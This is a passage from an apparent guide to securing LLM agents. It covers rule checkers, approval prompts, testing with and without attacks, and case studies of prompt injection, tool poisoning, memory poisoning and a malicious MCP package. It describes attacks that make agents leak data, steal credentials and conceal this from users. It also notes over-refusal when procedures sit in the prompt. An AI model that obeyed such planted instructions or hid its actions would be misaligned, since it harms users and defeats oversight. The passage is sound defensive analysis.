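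AgentSpec's language has no terms for "before" or "after". Developers can make a check depend on the agent's earlier steps, but they have to write that part as ordinary code.

### How Agent-C checks a call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) introduces Agent-C, whose rule language can specify the order of an agent's actions. Agent-C keeps a trace, a numbered list of the agent's tool calls. Each entry holds the tool's name, its arguments, its output, and any facts from the tool's database that the rules need, such as which customer owns an order. The tool's developer supplies read-only functions that look up these facts.

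The main predicates are Before and After. Before(*P*, *φ*₁, *P*′, *φ*₂) means that whenever the agent calls tool *P* under condition *φ*₁, it must already have called tool *P*′ in a way that meets condition *φ*₂. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists":

∀*t*: (tool(*t*) = *P* and *φ*₁) ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: (tool(*t*′) = *P*′ and *φ*₂)

The After predicate requires the second call to come later, so *t*′ > *t*. Other predicates apply a condition to every call of a tool, or require a particular call or sequence of calls.

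When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to an SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare policies. The solver looks for a way to complete the run that satisfies every rule. If none exists, Agent-C refuses the call before the tool runs.

Agent-C blocks a call immediately if a required earlier action is missing, because nothing the agent does later can fix that. It doesn't block a call over a required later action, because the agent may still take it. Agent-C checks for these later actions when the model tries to finish, and ends the run in an error state if one is missing. For example, if a rule required the office assistant to delete its temporary copy of the salaries after sending the report, Agent-C could detect that the copy still existed but couldn't guarantee its deletion.

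After a refusal, the model has to generate another call. If Agent-C can access the model's token probabilities, as it can with open-weight models, it discards only the faulty part of the output and lets the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose all of these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the context and the run continues. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of ordinary retail tasks when Agent-C discarded only the faulty part, and 36.5% when it discarded the whole call and prompted again.

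### A customer asks about an order

In one of the retail tests, a simulated customer wants to exchange two tea kettles. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. The Before rule for `get_order_details` requires that an earlier identification succeeded and returned the customer ID of the requested order's owner.

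| Step | Call the model proposes | Identification in the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order_details` for the kettle order | None | The solver finds no valid way to complete the run, and Agent-C refuses the call |
| 2 | `find_user_id_by_name_zip` with the customer's name and zip code | None | The call is valid, and the tool returns the customer's ID |
| 3 | `get_order_details` for the same order | The customer's ID | The ID matches the order's owner, so the tool runs |

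The agent then completed the exchange. The researchers ran the same task with DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges each call. With DynaGuard, the agent opened the order and disclosed its details without establishing who the customer was, and it failed to complete the exchange.

Checking that an order belongs to the customer matters as much as checking the sequence of actions. In another test, a customer gave her real email address, then asked to return a laptop from somebody else's order. The agent with AgentSpec identified her correctly but then tried to open the other person's order. Agent-C blocked that call because the order owner's ID didn't match hers. *MENTOR* (2026), a newer system, also uses a solver to tie a rule to particular values. For example, checking the distance between one pair of cities can't satisfy a rule about booking a train between a different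 pair.

### Results for Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, in which a language model plays the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each field, where the customer tries to get the agent to break the company's policy. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

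| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The conformance figures combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, which hides a large difference between the two. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93.0% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones.

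The utility figures come from the paper's abstract, and those in its detailed results are lower. There, Agent-C still raises the combined retail and airline result, weighted by the number of tasks, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. A guardrail can raise utility because a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, and the model gets another chance to do so when a call is refused.

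Three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 averaged 38% conformance without guardrails, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so an experienced AgentSpec user might have done better. AgentSpec also completed slightly more of the ordinary airline tasks with the largest Qwen3 model, 38.7% against 35.8%. With that model, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

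The attacker in these tests was always the customer, so the tests don't measure how well Agent-C would handle an instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's output.

### Rules as small state machines

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that represents each rule as a small state machine. It updates the state machine after every call, so it doesn't have to run a solver each time. For a rule against refunds before a policy check, the state machine only needs to record whether the check has happened. If the agent proposes a refund too early, ContrAgent blocks it and tells the model which call to make first. ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

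They tested it, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, on SOPBench, which covers customer service in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
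| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the model refuse many legitimate requests, especially when procedures were long. The prompt was also less effective with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where it blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. With ContrAgent, the weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks (68%) because a checker can't make a model more capable.

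Xiao and colleagues also tested a rule about untrusted input on recorded prompt injection attacks from AgentDojo. The rule blocks an action if its target, such as an email address, first appeared in a tool's output and isn't one the task needs. On GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. The researchers took the list of legitimate targets from the benchmark's own solutions, which a company wouldn't have. The rule can also miss an address that the model has rewritten, because it looks for matching values.

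### What 100% conformance leaves out

Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally under Agent-C satisfies the rules as written, so the design should produce a conformance score of 100%. That score shows that the software enforced its rules, but the rules may not cover everything the company cares about.

Missing rules can leave many unsafe runs uncaught. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs through ContrAgent, which caught 75.1% of them. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the customer's main request had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to requirements their rules didn't cover.

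A rule can also be looser than the policy behind it. The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt and still tried to refund a card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, but Agent-C blocked it. However, the printed rule accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card" and doesn't check whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks this, an agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card and still score 100%.

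False data causes similar trouble. Agent-C assumes that the tools' databases are consistent and that no other process changes them during the run. If the shop's database lists the wrong owner for an order, the rule will let the wrong person open it. The rule will also let in an impostor who knows a customer's name and zip code, because the identification step succeeds. Like a fixed plan, ordering rules can't stop a false market figure in the pay survey from reaching the department heads.

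Language models can help write the rules. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's retail rules from the policy document and an example, and its rules scored the same as the hand-written ones. ContrAgent also uses a model to draft rules, then translates each formula back into English for a person to review. A reviewer who read the gift card rule in English would be more likely to notice the gap.

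### Human confirmation as an ordering rule

When an action needs human approval, that approval is a required predecessor. For example, before the agent deletes a file, someone must have approved that deletion. To enforce this, the checker needs a reliable record of the approval.

In Agent-C's retail tests, the agent records the customer's approval by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. The example rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier call to this tool that names the same action and order. Since the model makes this call, it could record an approval that the customer never gave, and the trace would still conform to the rule. The harness should create the record itself, from a button or a channel that the model can't write to.

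The approval also has to come at the right time. ContrAgent's examples include a rule that sending a message needs fresh confirmation after the agent reads untrusted content. The formula printed for it, where G means "always", U means "until" and ¬ means "not", is

(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send

This requires only that some confirmation come before the first message. An employee could confirm an email at the start, the agent could then read a hostile page, and the message would still go out. To match the description, the rule has to start again at every untrusted read:

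G(read → ((¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send))

One confirmation could still cover several messages under this version. The harness can prevent that by tying each approval to one exact call, as APPA does.

### What the person should see

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which may look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a user who sees only these will probably approve.

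Hossain and colleagues recommend that a prompt show the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action about to run, and a one-sentence summary of its combined effect, with links to the steps behind it. All of this should come from the system's own record, not from the agent's account of what it did. For the salary email, the summary might read, "This message is based on the salary spreadsheet and goes to nine people, one of them outside the company."

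They tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
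| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether organising that information around the consequence also helped. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with this design than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 actions with each design.

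In a test where half the requests were unsafe, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions even with the best design. Employees who rarely see an attack may be less alert than the participants were.

Code can block many of these actions without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues used the software behind their prompts as an automatic gate, an agent running Llama-3.1-8B carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 ordinary runs, down from 104. The software returns "unknown" when records are incomplete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with a note of what is missing.

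### When to ask

People who see too many approval prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with coding agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a developer who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever code is inside it.

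*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a long record of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust in the agent. A harness that learns from past approvals could therefore grant permissions the user never carefully considered. The study proposes stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

Reducing the number of approval prompts may not make people more careful with the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or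 "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was working. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan compared whole designs, so the results don't show which feature caused the difference. The unrequested actions weren't attacks, and some, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, did little harm.

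The company should set some rules to "allow" or "never" in advance, instead of leaving every rule to its employees or setting every rule to "ask". For example, it can let the office assistant read the pay survey without asking and forbid it from ever emailing salary data to an outside address. That leaves few cases for a person to judge.

Another way to reduce interruptions is to have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) contrasts this with "always allow" buttons, which reduce prompts but quietly widen what the agent may do. Approving a plan also lets the user see the order of the steps, though the approval can't cover details the agent doesn't know yet. The employee could approve the plan for the salary report at the start, but that would be before the summary exists. The assistant should therefore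 ask once more after it has read the survey and written the email, and show the text and every recipient's address.

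## Testing an agent and reading the results

The company has labels, rules and approval prompts around the office assistant, but it hasn't tested them together. One unlabelled tool could make the other defences ineffective. A test should show whether the whole system stops an attack and whether the employee still gets a usable salary report. Knowing how to run such a test also helps the company interpret other people's results, because "0.5% attack success" can mean very different things.

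### Choosing the attacker and the harm

The tester starts with the inventory and picks the attackers that the company wants to withstand. One might be able to edit only the pay survey. Another might run the server behind `fetch_url`, and so control both the tool's description and its results. For each attacker, the tester decides how much the attacker knows about the assistant's tools and defences, whether they can see its responses, and how many tries they get. Someone who can post on the survey's site every day may get hundreds. Overestimating an attacker's knowledge is safer than underestimating it, because a defence that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one.

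The tester then defines harm precisely enough for a program to check. For the salary report, harm could mean that an email based on the spreadsheet reaches an address that isn't on the approved list, which a program can check in the mail server's log. For a false market figure, the program could instead compare the figure in the summary with the true one. The tester should use a copy of the system, with invented salaries and with mailboxes that the company controls, so that a successful attack hurts nobody.

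The success rate depends heavily on when the tester counts an attack as successful. MCPTox counted calls that the model merely requested. In the cross-framework study of tool poisoning, the rate was 22.9% for harmful steps but 2.8% for confirmed theft of the secret. For the office assistant, counting requested calls tests only the model. To decide whether to deploy the assistant, the company needs to count delivered emails, which tests the whole system. If the model requests many more harmful emails than are delivered, the checks outside the model are blocking most of them, and a fault in those checks would be serious.

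### Running the same tasks with and without attacks

The tester gives the assistant the same tasks in four conditions.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the defence** | How much work the assistant can do | Whether the attacks work at all |
| **With the defence** | How much work the defence costs | How much harm still gets through, and whether the work still gets done |

Skipping any of the four can lead to a wrong conclusion. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email tests, for example, LLaMA-3.3-70B sent unauthorised emails almost as often without a false claim of authority as with one. A tester who ran only the attacks might have concluded that the false claim caused all the unauthorised emails.

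If attacks fail against the undefended agent, they can't show whether a defence works. An agent that refuses every request gets a perfect security score, so the tester also has to count the ordinary tasks it completes, the approvals it asks for and the time it takes. Completed work matters during attacks too. If a line in the pay survey stops the monthly report from going out, the attacker has done some damage even if no data leaks.

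The tester should change only one thing between conditions. If the company switches models and adds a filter in the same week, a lower attack success rate won't show which change helped. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) applies this principle in an "isolated-variable" method drawn from a study of 14 models.

The results no longer apply once the company changes the model, a tool, a description, a permission or the system prompt. Even an upgrade can make security worse: Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor on tool poisoning. The company can automatically rerun a small set of attacks after every change and run the longer test only for new models and new tools.

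### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) and AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) are two early test sets for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent sorts its attacks by the type of harm they cause. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, with hostile instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. It measures completed work as well as successful attacks, and many papers on defences use it, including FIDES, Progent and IPIGuard.

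Both test sets cover agents that call tools, but not coding agents or agents that operate a screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier benchmarks, including these two. None of the eight required an attack to stay hidden from the user or received regular updates.

AgentDojo's age is now the bigger problem. In the tests for *Trident*, none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with no defence added. A score of zero on a recent model is weak evidence of security, because its developer has had two years to train against attacks like these. AgentDojo can still be used to measure how much a defence interferes with ordinary work, or to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

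### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed attack is text that the tester wrote in advance and uses unchanged on every system. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, sees what fails and tries something else, as a real attacker would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, late 2025) showed how much this matters. Its adaptive attacks got past many published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules), including some whose developers had reported attack success rates of zero. The earlier results may still have been correct, because the developers had mostly tested their defences against attacks that other people had written before those defences existed.

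Defences that rely on a model's judgement of text are the most exposed, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until the judgement changes. The refined instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues tested on Kimi K2.6 failed this way. Rewording can't change a rule in ordinary code that forbids email to outside addresses, though an adaptive attacker may find another outgoing route that the rule doesn't cover.

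Adaptive tests cost more and are harder to repeat exactly, since two skilled attackers will try different things. A company can use a fixed test set to compare one version of the assistant with the next, and an adaptive test to judge how well it resists attack. The adaptive tester should know how the defences work and have enough time to fail repeatedly.

### The public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, held a public competition in which people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

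Eighteen scenarios involved agents that used tools in fields such as healthcare and finance, fifteen involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operated a screen. In each, a user had given the agent an ordinary task, and the participant wrote the text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. The participant's goal was to make the agent take a specific harmful action related to the task. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user missed it.

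In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, then a language model scored the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

The headline rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack must also stay hidden to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the 8.5%. Concealment matters when a user might notice the damage in time to reverse it. For a company worried about leaked salaries, the 16% is more relevant, because an email that has left the company can't be recalled even if the assistant mentions it.

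The choice of denominator matters as well. Participants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, judged or not:

successes ÷ all attempts = 8,648 ÷ 271,588 ≈ 3.2%

successes ÷ submitted attempts = 8,648 ÷ 67,634 ≈ 12.8%

The lower figure counts every abandoned experiment as a failure, while the higher one leaves out most of the attempts that participants could see had failed. Both are correct, but a reader comparing either with another study's figure needs to know which of the two they are using.

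Attack success can also be measured as the share of scenarios that participants broke at least once. The per-model results cover 37 scenarios, excluding four from a trial round. Participants broke all 37 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 with Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on Opus therefore succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but 35.1% of scenarios.

### How far the competition's results apply

Under the rules, participants had more information than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had used. Gray Swan also asked providers to switch off their filters, and turned off extended reasoning in most of the models. The results therefore apply to models without the protection a finished product might have.

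Dziemian and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability when the attacker has a single turn. The rates average over novices and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert who concentrated on one model might do much better than the average. The competition also excluded attacks that unfold over several turns.

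Effort was uneven too, because participants could move freely between models and scenarios. GPT-5.1 was available only for the last part. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between that number and the success rate. Anthropic proposed the competition, and employees of several developers are among the paper's authors, but participants saw random names instead of the models' real ones, so they probably didn't go easier on any particular company. The large differences between models are probably real, but the exact percentages shouldn't be read as the risk in any deployment.

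A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance.

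The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on the original models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a weak model, worked on Opus, so a tester who used only those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, even though participants had broken it in 13 scenarios. The same collection succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which shows progress between versions.

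Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. Some developers have since added its tests to their checks before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists four Gray Swan tests of the company's first open-weight model, including an evaluation in the same arena and a public challenge that paid people for finding indirect injections.

### From one attempt to many

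Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high risk. If each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.005, this gives

- 100 attempts: 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%
- 500 attempts: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

Real attempts aren't independent. An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, and attacks succeed 5% of the time in one and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 0.5%. If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would be expected to break 92% of the scenarios after 500 attempts at each. In this test, they would almost certainly break only the weak one, or 10%. A company whose assistant resembles the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the 0.5% average.

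In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If participants had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke only 35%. Uneven effort explains some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

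Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, depart even further from the formula. When the model operated a screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the measured success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, because people learn from their failures and can reuse successful attacks elsewhere. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks in the competition worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas.

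A tester should measure the effect of repeated attempts by attacking each scenario many times and reporting the share of scenarios in which an attack has succeeded after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The company can then reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets, for example by suspending the assistant's access to a site after a blocked call.

### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent attacks and all of them fail. The highest true rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the *p* that would produce 300 failures in a row 5% of the time:

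(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 independent attacks without a success.

The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such situations. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that no attack can succeed.

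The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future attacks. Three hundred rewordings of one idea are closer to one test than to 300. No one can draw a random sample of future attacks either, because attackers will choose whatever the test left out. The 1% is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty that should remain after a clean result.

### Figures from model developers

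Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The numbers in the table come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the models.

| Model | What the developer tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
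| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

The coding result for Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the 319-page system card. The Gray Swan results come from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI generated the direct attacks on GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained through self-play.

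Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The table subtracts these figures from 100%. The indirect figure matters more for an office assistant that reads web pages for a trusted employee. About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded in OpenAI's tests, but the chance of a breach at a company using the model also depends on how often attackers try and what the other defences stop.

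The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted every prompt injection attempt in the coding test but often failed when it operated a computer through the screen, so a buyer should look for results from the tests closest to its own use.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, followed eight days later. A buyer can't assume that either model performs like its predecessors. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) indicate that section 5.2 of the Fable 5.2 system card covers prompt injection.

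*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name), describes a benchmark built on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial reason to advertise attacks that others missed, but if its claim is right, a buyer who relied on any other known benchmark would have seen no successful attacks on a model that is vulnerable.

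### What a tester's report must contain

If an outside firm tests the office assistant, the firm's report should give the company all of the following. The entries on the right are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact system tested | Model version, reasoning setting, system prompt, tool descriptions, permissions and active safeguards, with dates |
| Attacker's powers | Can edit the pay survey; knows the tools and the policies; sees whether each attempt worked |
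| Type of attack | 20 fixed attacks per scenario, then 30 that the testers adapted to the defences |
| Definition of harm | The test mail server delivers salary data to an address that isn't approved |
| Counts | 3 successes in 2,000 attempts, in 2 of 40 scenarios; 11 further runs ended in errors |
| Results without the defence | 420 successes in 2,000 attempts with the same scenarios and limits |
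| Ordinary work | 91 of 100 tasks completed with the defence and 96 without; 0.8 approval requests per task |
| Successful attacks | A record of each execution path and the check that should have stopped it |
| Gaps | No test of a hostile tool supplier or of memories from earlier sessions |
| Testers | Who did the work, who paid, and how much time they had |

The company can use the counts to calculate whichever rate it needs. Here the attack success rate is 0.15% per attempt and 5% per scenario. If a report gave only one of those percentages, readers couldn't tell whether the three successes came from one weakness or several.

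The company should send the report back if it lacks either the results without the defence or the results on ordinary work, since neither can be worked out from the other numbers. It should also read the three runs in which the attack succeeded before looking at any average. If the agent sent salary data to a stranger in one of them because nobody had labelled `fetch_url`, the company can add the label, include that attack in its fixed set and ask the firm to test again.

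## Monitoring a running agent and responding to a compromise

Even a thorough test covers only the attacks its testers thought of, so the company has to keep monitoring the office assistant after employees start using it. Cases involving real products show what to look for and what a response has to cover.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

| Case | Entry point | Resulting action | Demonstration or real attack? | Fix |
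|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | An email | Copilot could leak data from its context | Demonstration | Microsoft patched it |
| GitHub MCP (2025) | A public issue | The agent copied private data into a public pull request | Demonstration | Partial; users have to limit the agent's access |
| `postmark-mcp` (2025) | An update to a package | The tool sent a hidden copy of every email to an outsider | Real attack | Users have to uninstall it and replace exposed passwords |
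| Claude for Chrome (July 2026) | Another browser extension | Claude could read the user's email, documents and calendar | Demonstration | Partial as of July |
| AgentForger, ChatGPT (July 2026) | A phishing link | The attacker gained an agent with the employee's access | Demonstration | OpenAI fixed it |
| Deadbugz (August 2026) | Proposed changes to public software projects | Tool descriptions told agents to look for credentials | Real campaign | Projects have to reject the changes and block the server |

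EchoLeak needed no click from the victim. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, one email could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched. The researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Customers of a hosted product usually have to trust the vendor about whether they were affected. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, a notice about a later Copilot flaw, tells customers that the company has fully dealt with the problem and that they need to do nothing. Customers need logs to find out whether anyone used such a flaw before the fix.

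The GitHub case cannot be completely fixed on the server, because the server worked as designed. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) recommends an ordering rule under which an agent that has opened one repository may not open another in the same session. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, and blocking them by default. GitHub warns that this doesn't stop leaks of other data. The demonstration had exposed the user's salary and plans to move abroad, which a scanner for tokens would not detect.

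The npm package `postmark-mcp` worked properly for 15 versions. The next version added a line that blind-copied every email to an outside server. Koi, the security company that discovered this, points out that the package still looked like a working email tool to the model. Postmark, the email service that the package impersonated, told users to remove it, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had emailed. The publisher deleted the package from npm, but this didn't remove copies already installed.

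*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign in which a server offered a harmless text formatter and a summariser. After three tool calls, the server began returning different tool descriptions, which told the agent to find credentials and hide this from the user. A reviewer who read the descriptions once, or a tester who made two calls, would have seen nothing wrong. The server also changed its prompt templates, so a host that uses templates from a server should pin them along with the tool descriptions. One GitHub account proposed adding the server to 23 projects within 74 minutes. None had merged the change when Fogel checked.

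*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) grouped four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days in July 2026. They covered a forged click in Claude for Chrome, a poisoned memory, a poisoned model, and connectors (ready-made links to outside services) that change after approval. The poisoned model belongs to the static supply chain because a company chooses its model before the agent runs.

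Claude for Chrome would start one of nine built-in tasks after a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click if it had permission to run code on Claude's website. By default the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode Claude read the user's data without approval. Anthropic had restricted outside requests to a fixed set of tasks in May, but the security firm Manifold Security found the gap still open eight versions later, according to The Hacker News (2026). Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the patch limited which tasks an extension could request but still let other extensions make requests. Until a full fix arrives, users can keep the approval step on and remove any extension that doesn't need access to Claude's site.

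MemGhost, an attack published the same month, used a single email to make an agent save hostile instructions to its memory. Forkast reports that, across 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 71.4% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK. The user saw no sign of the change.

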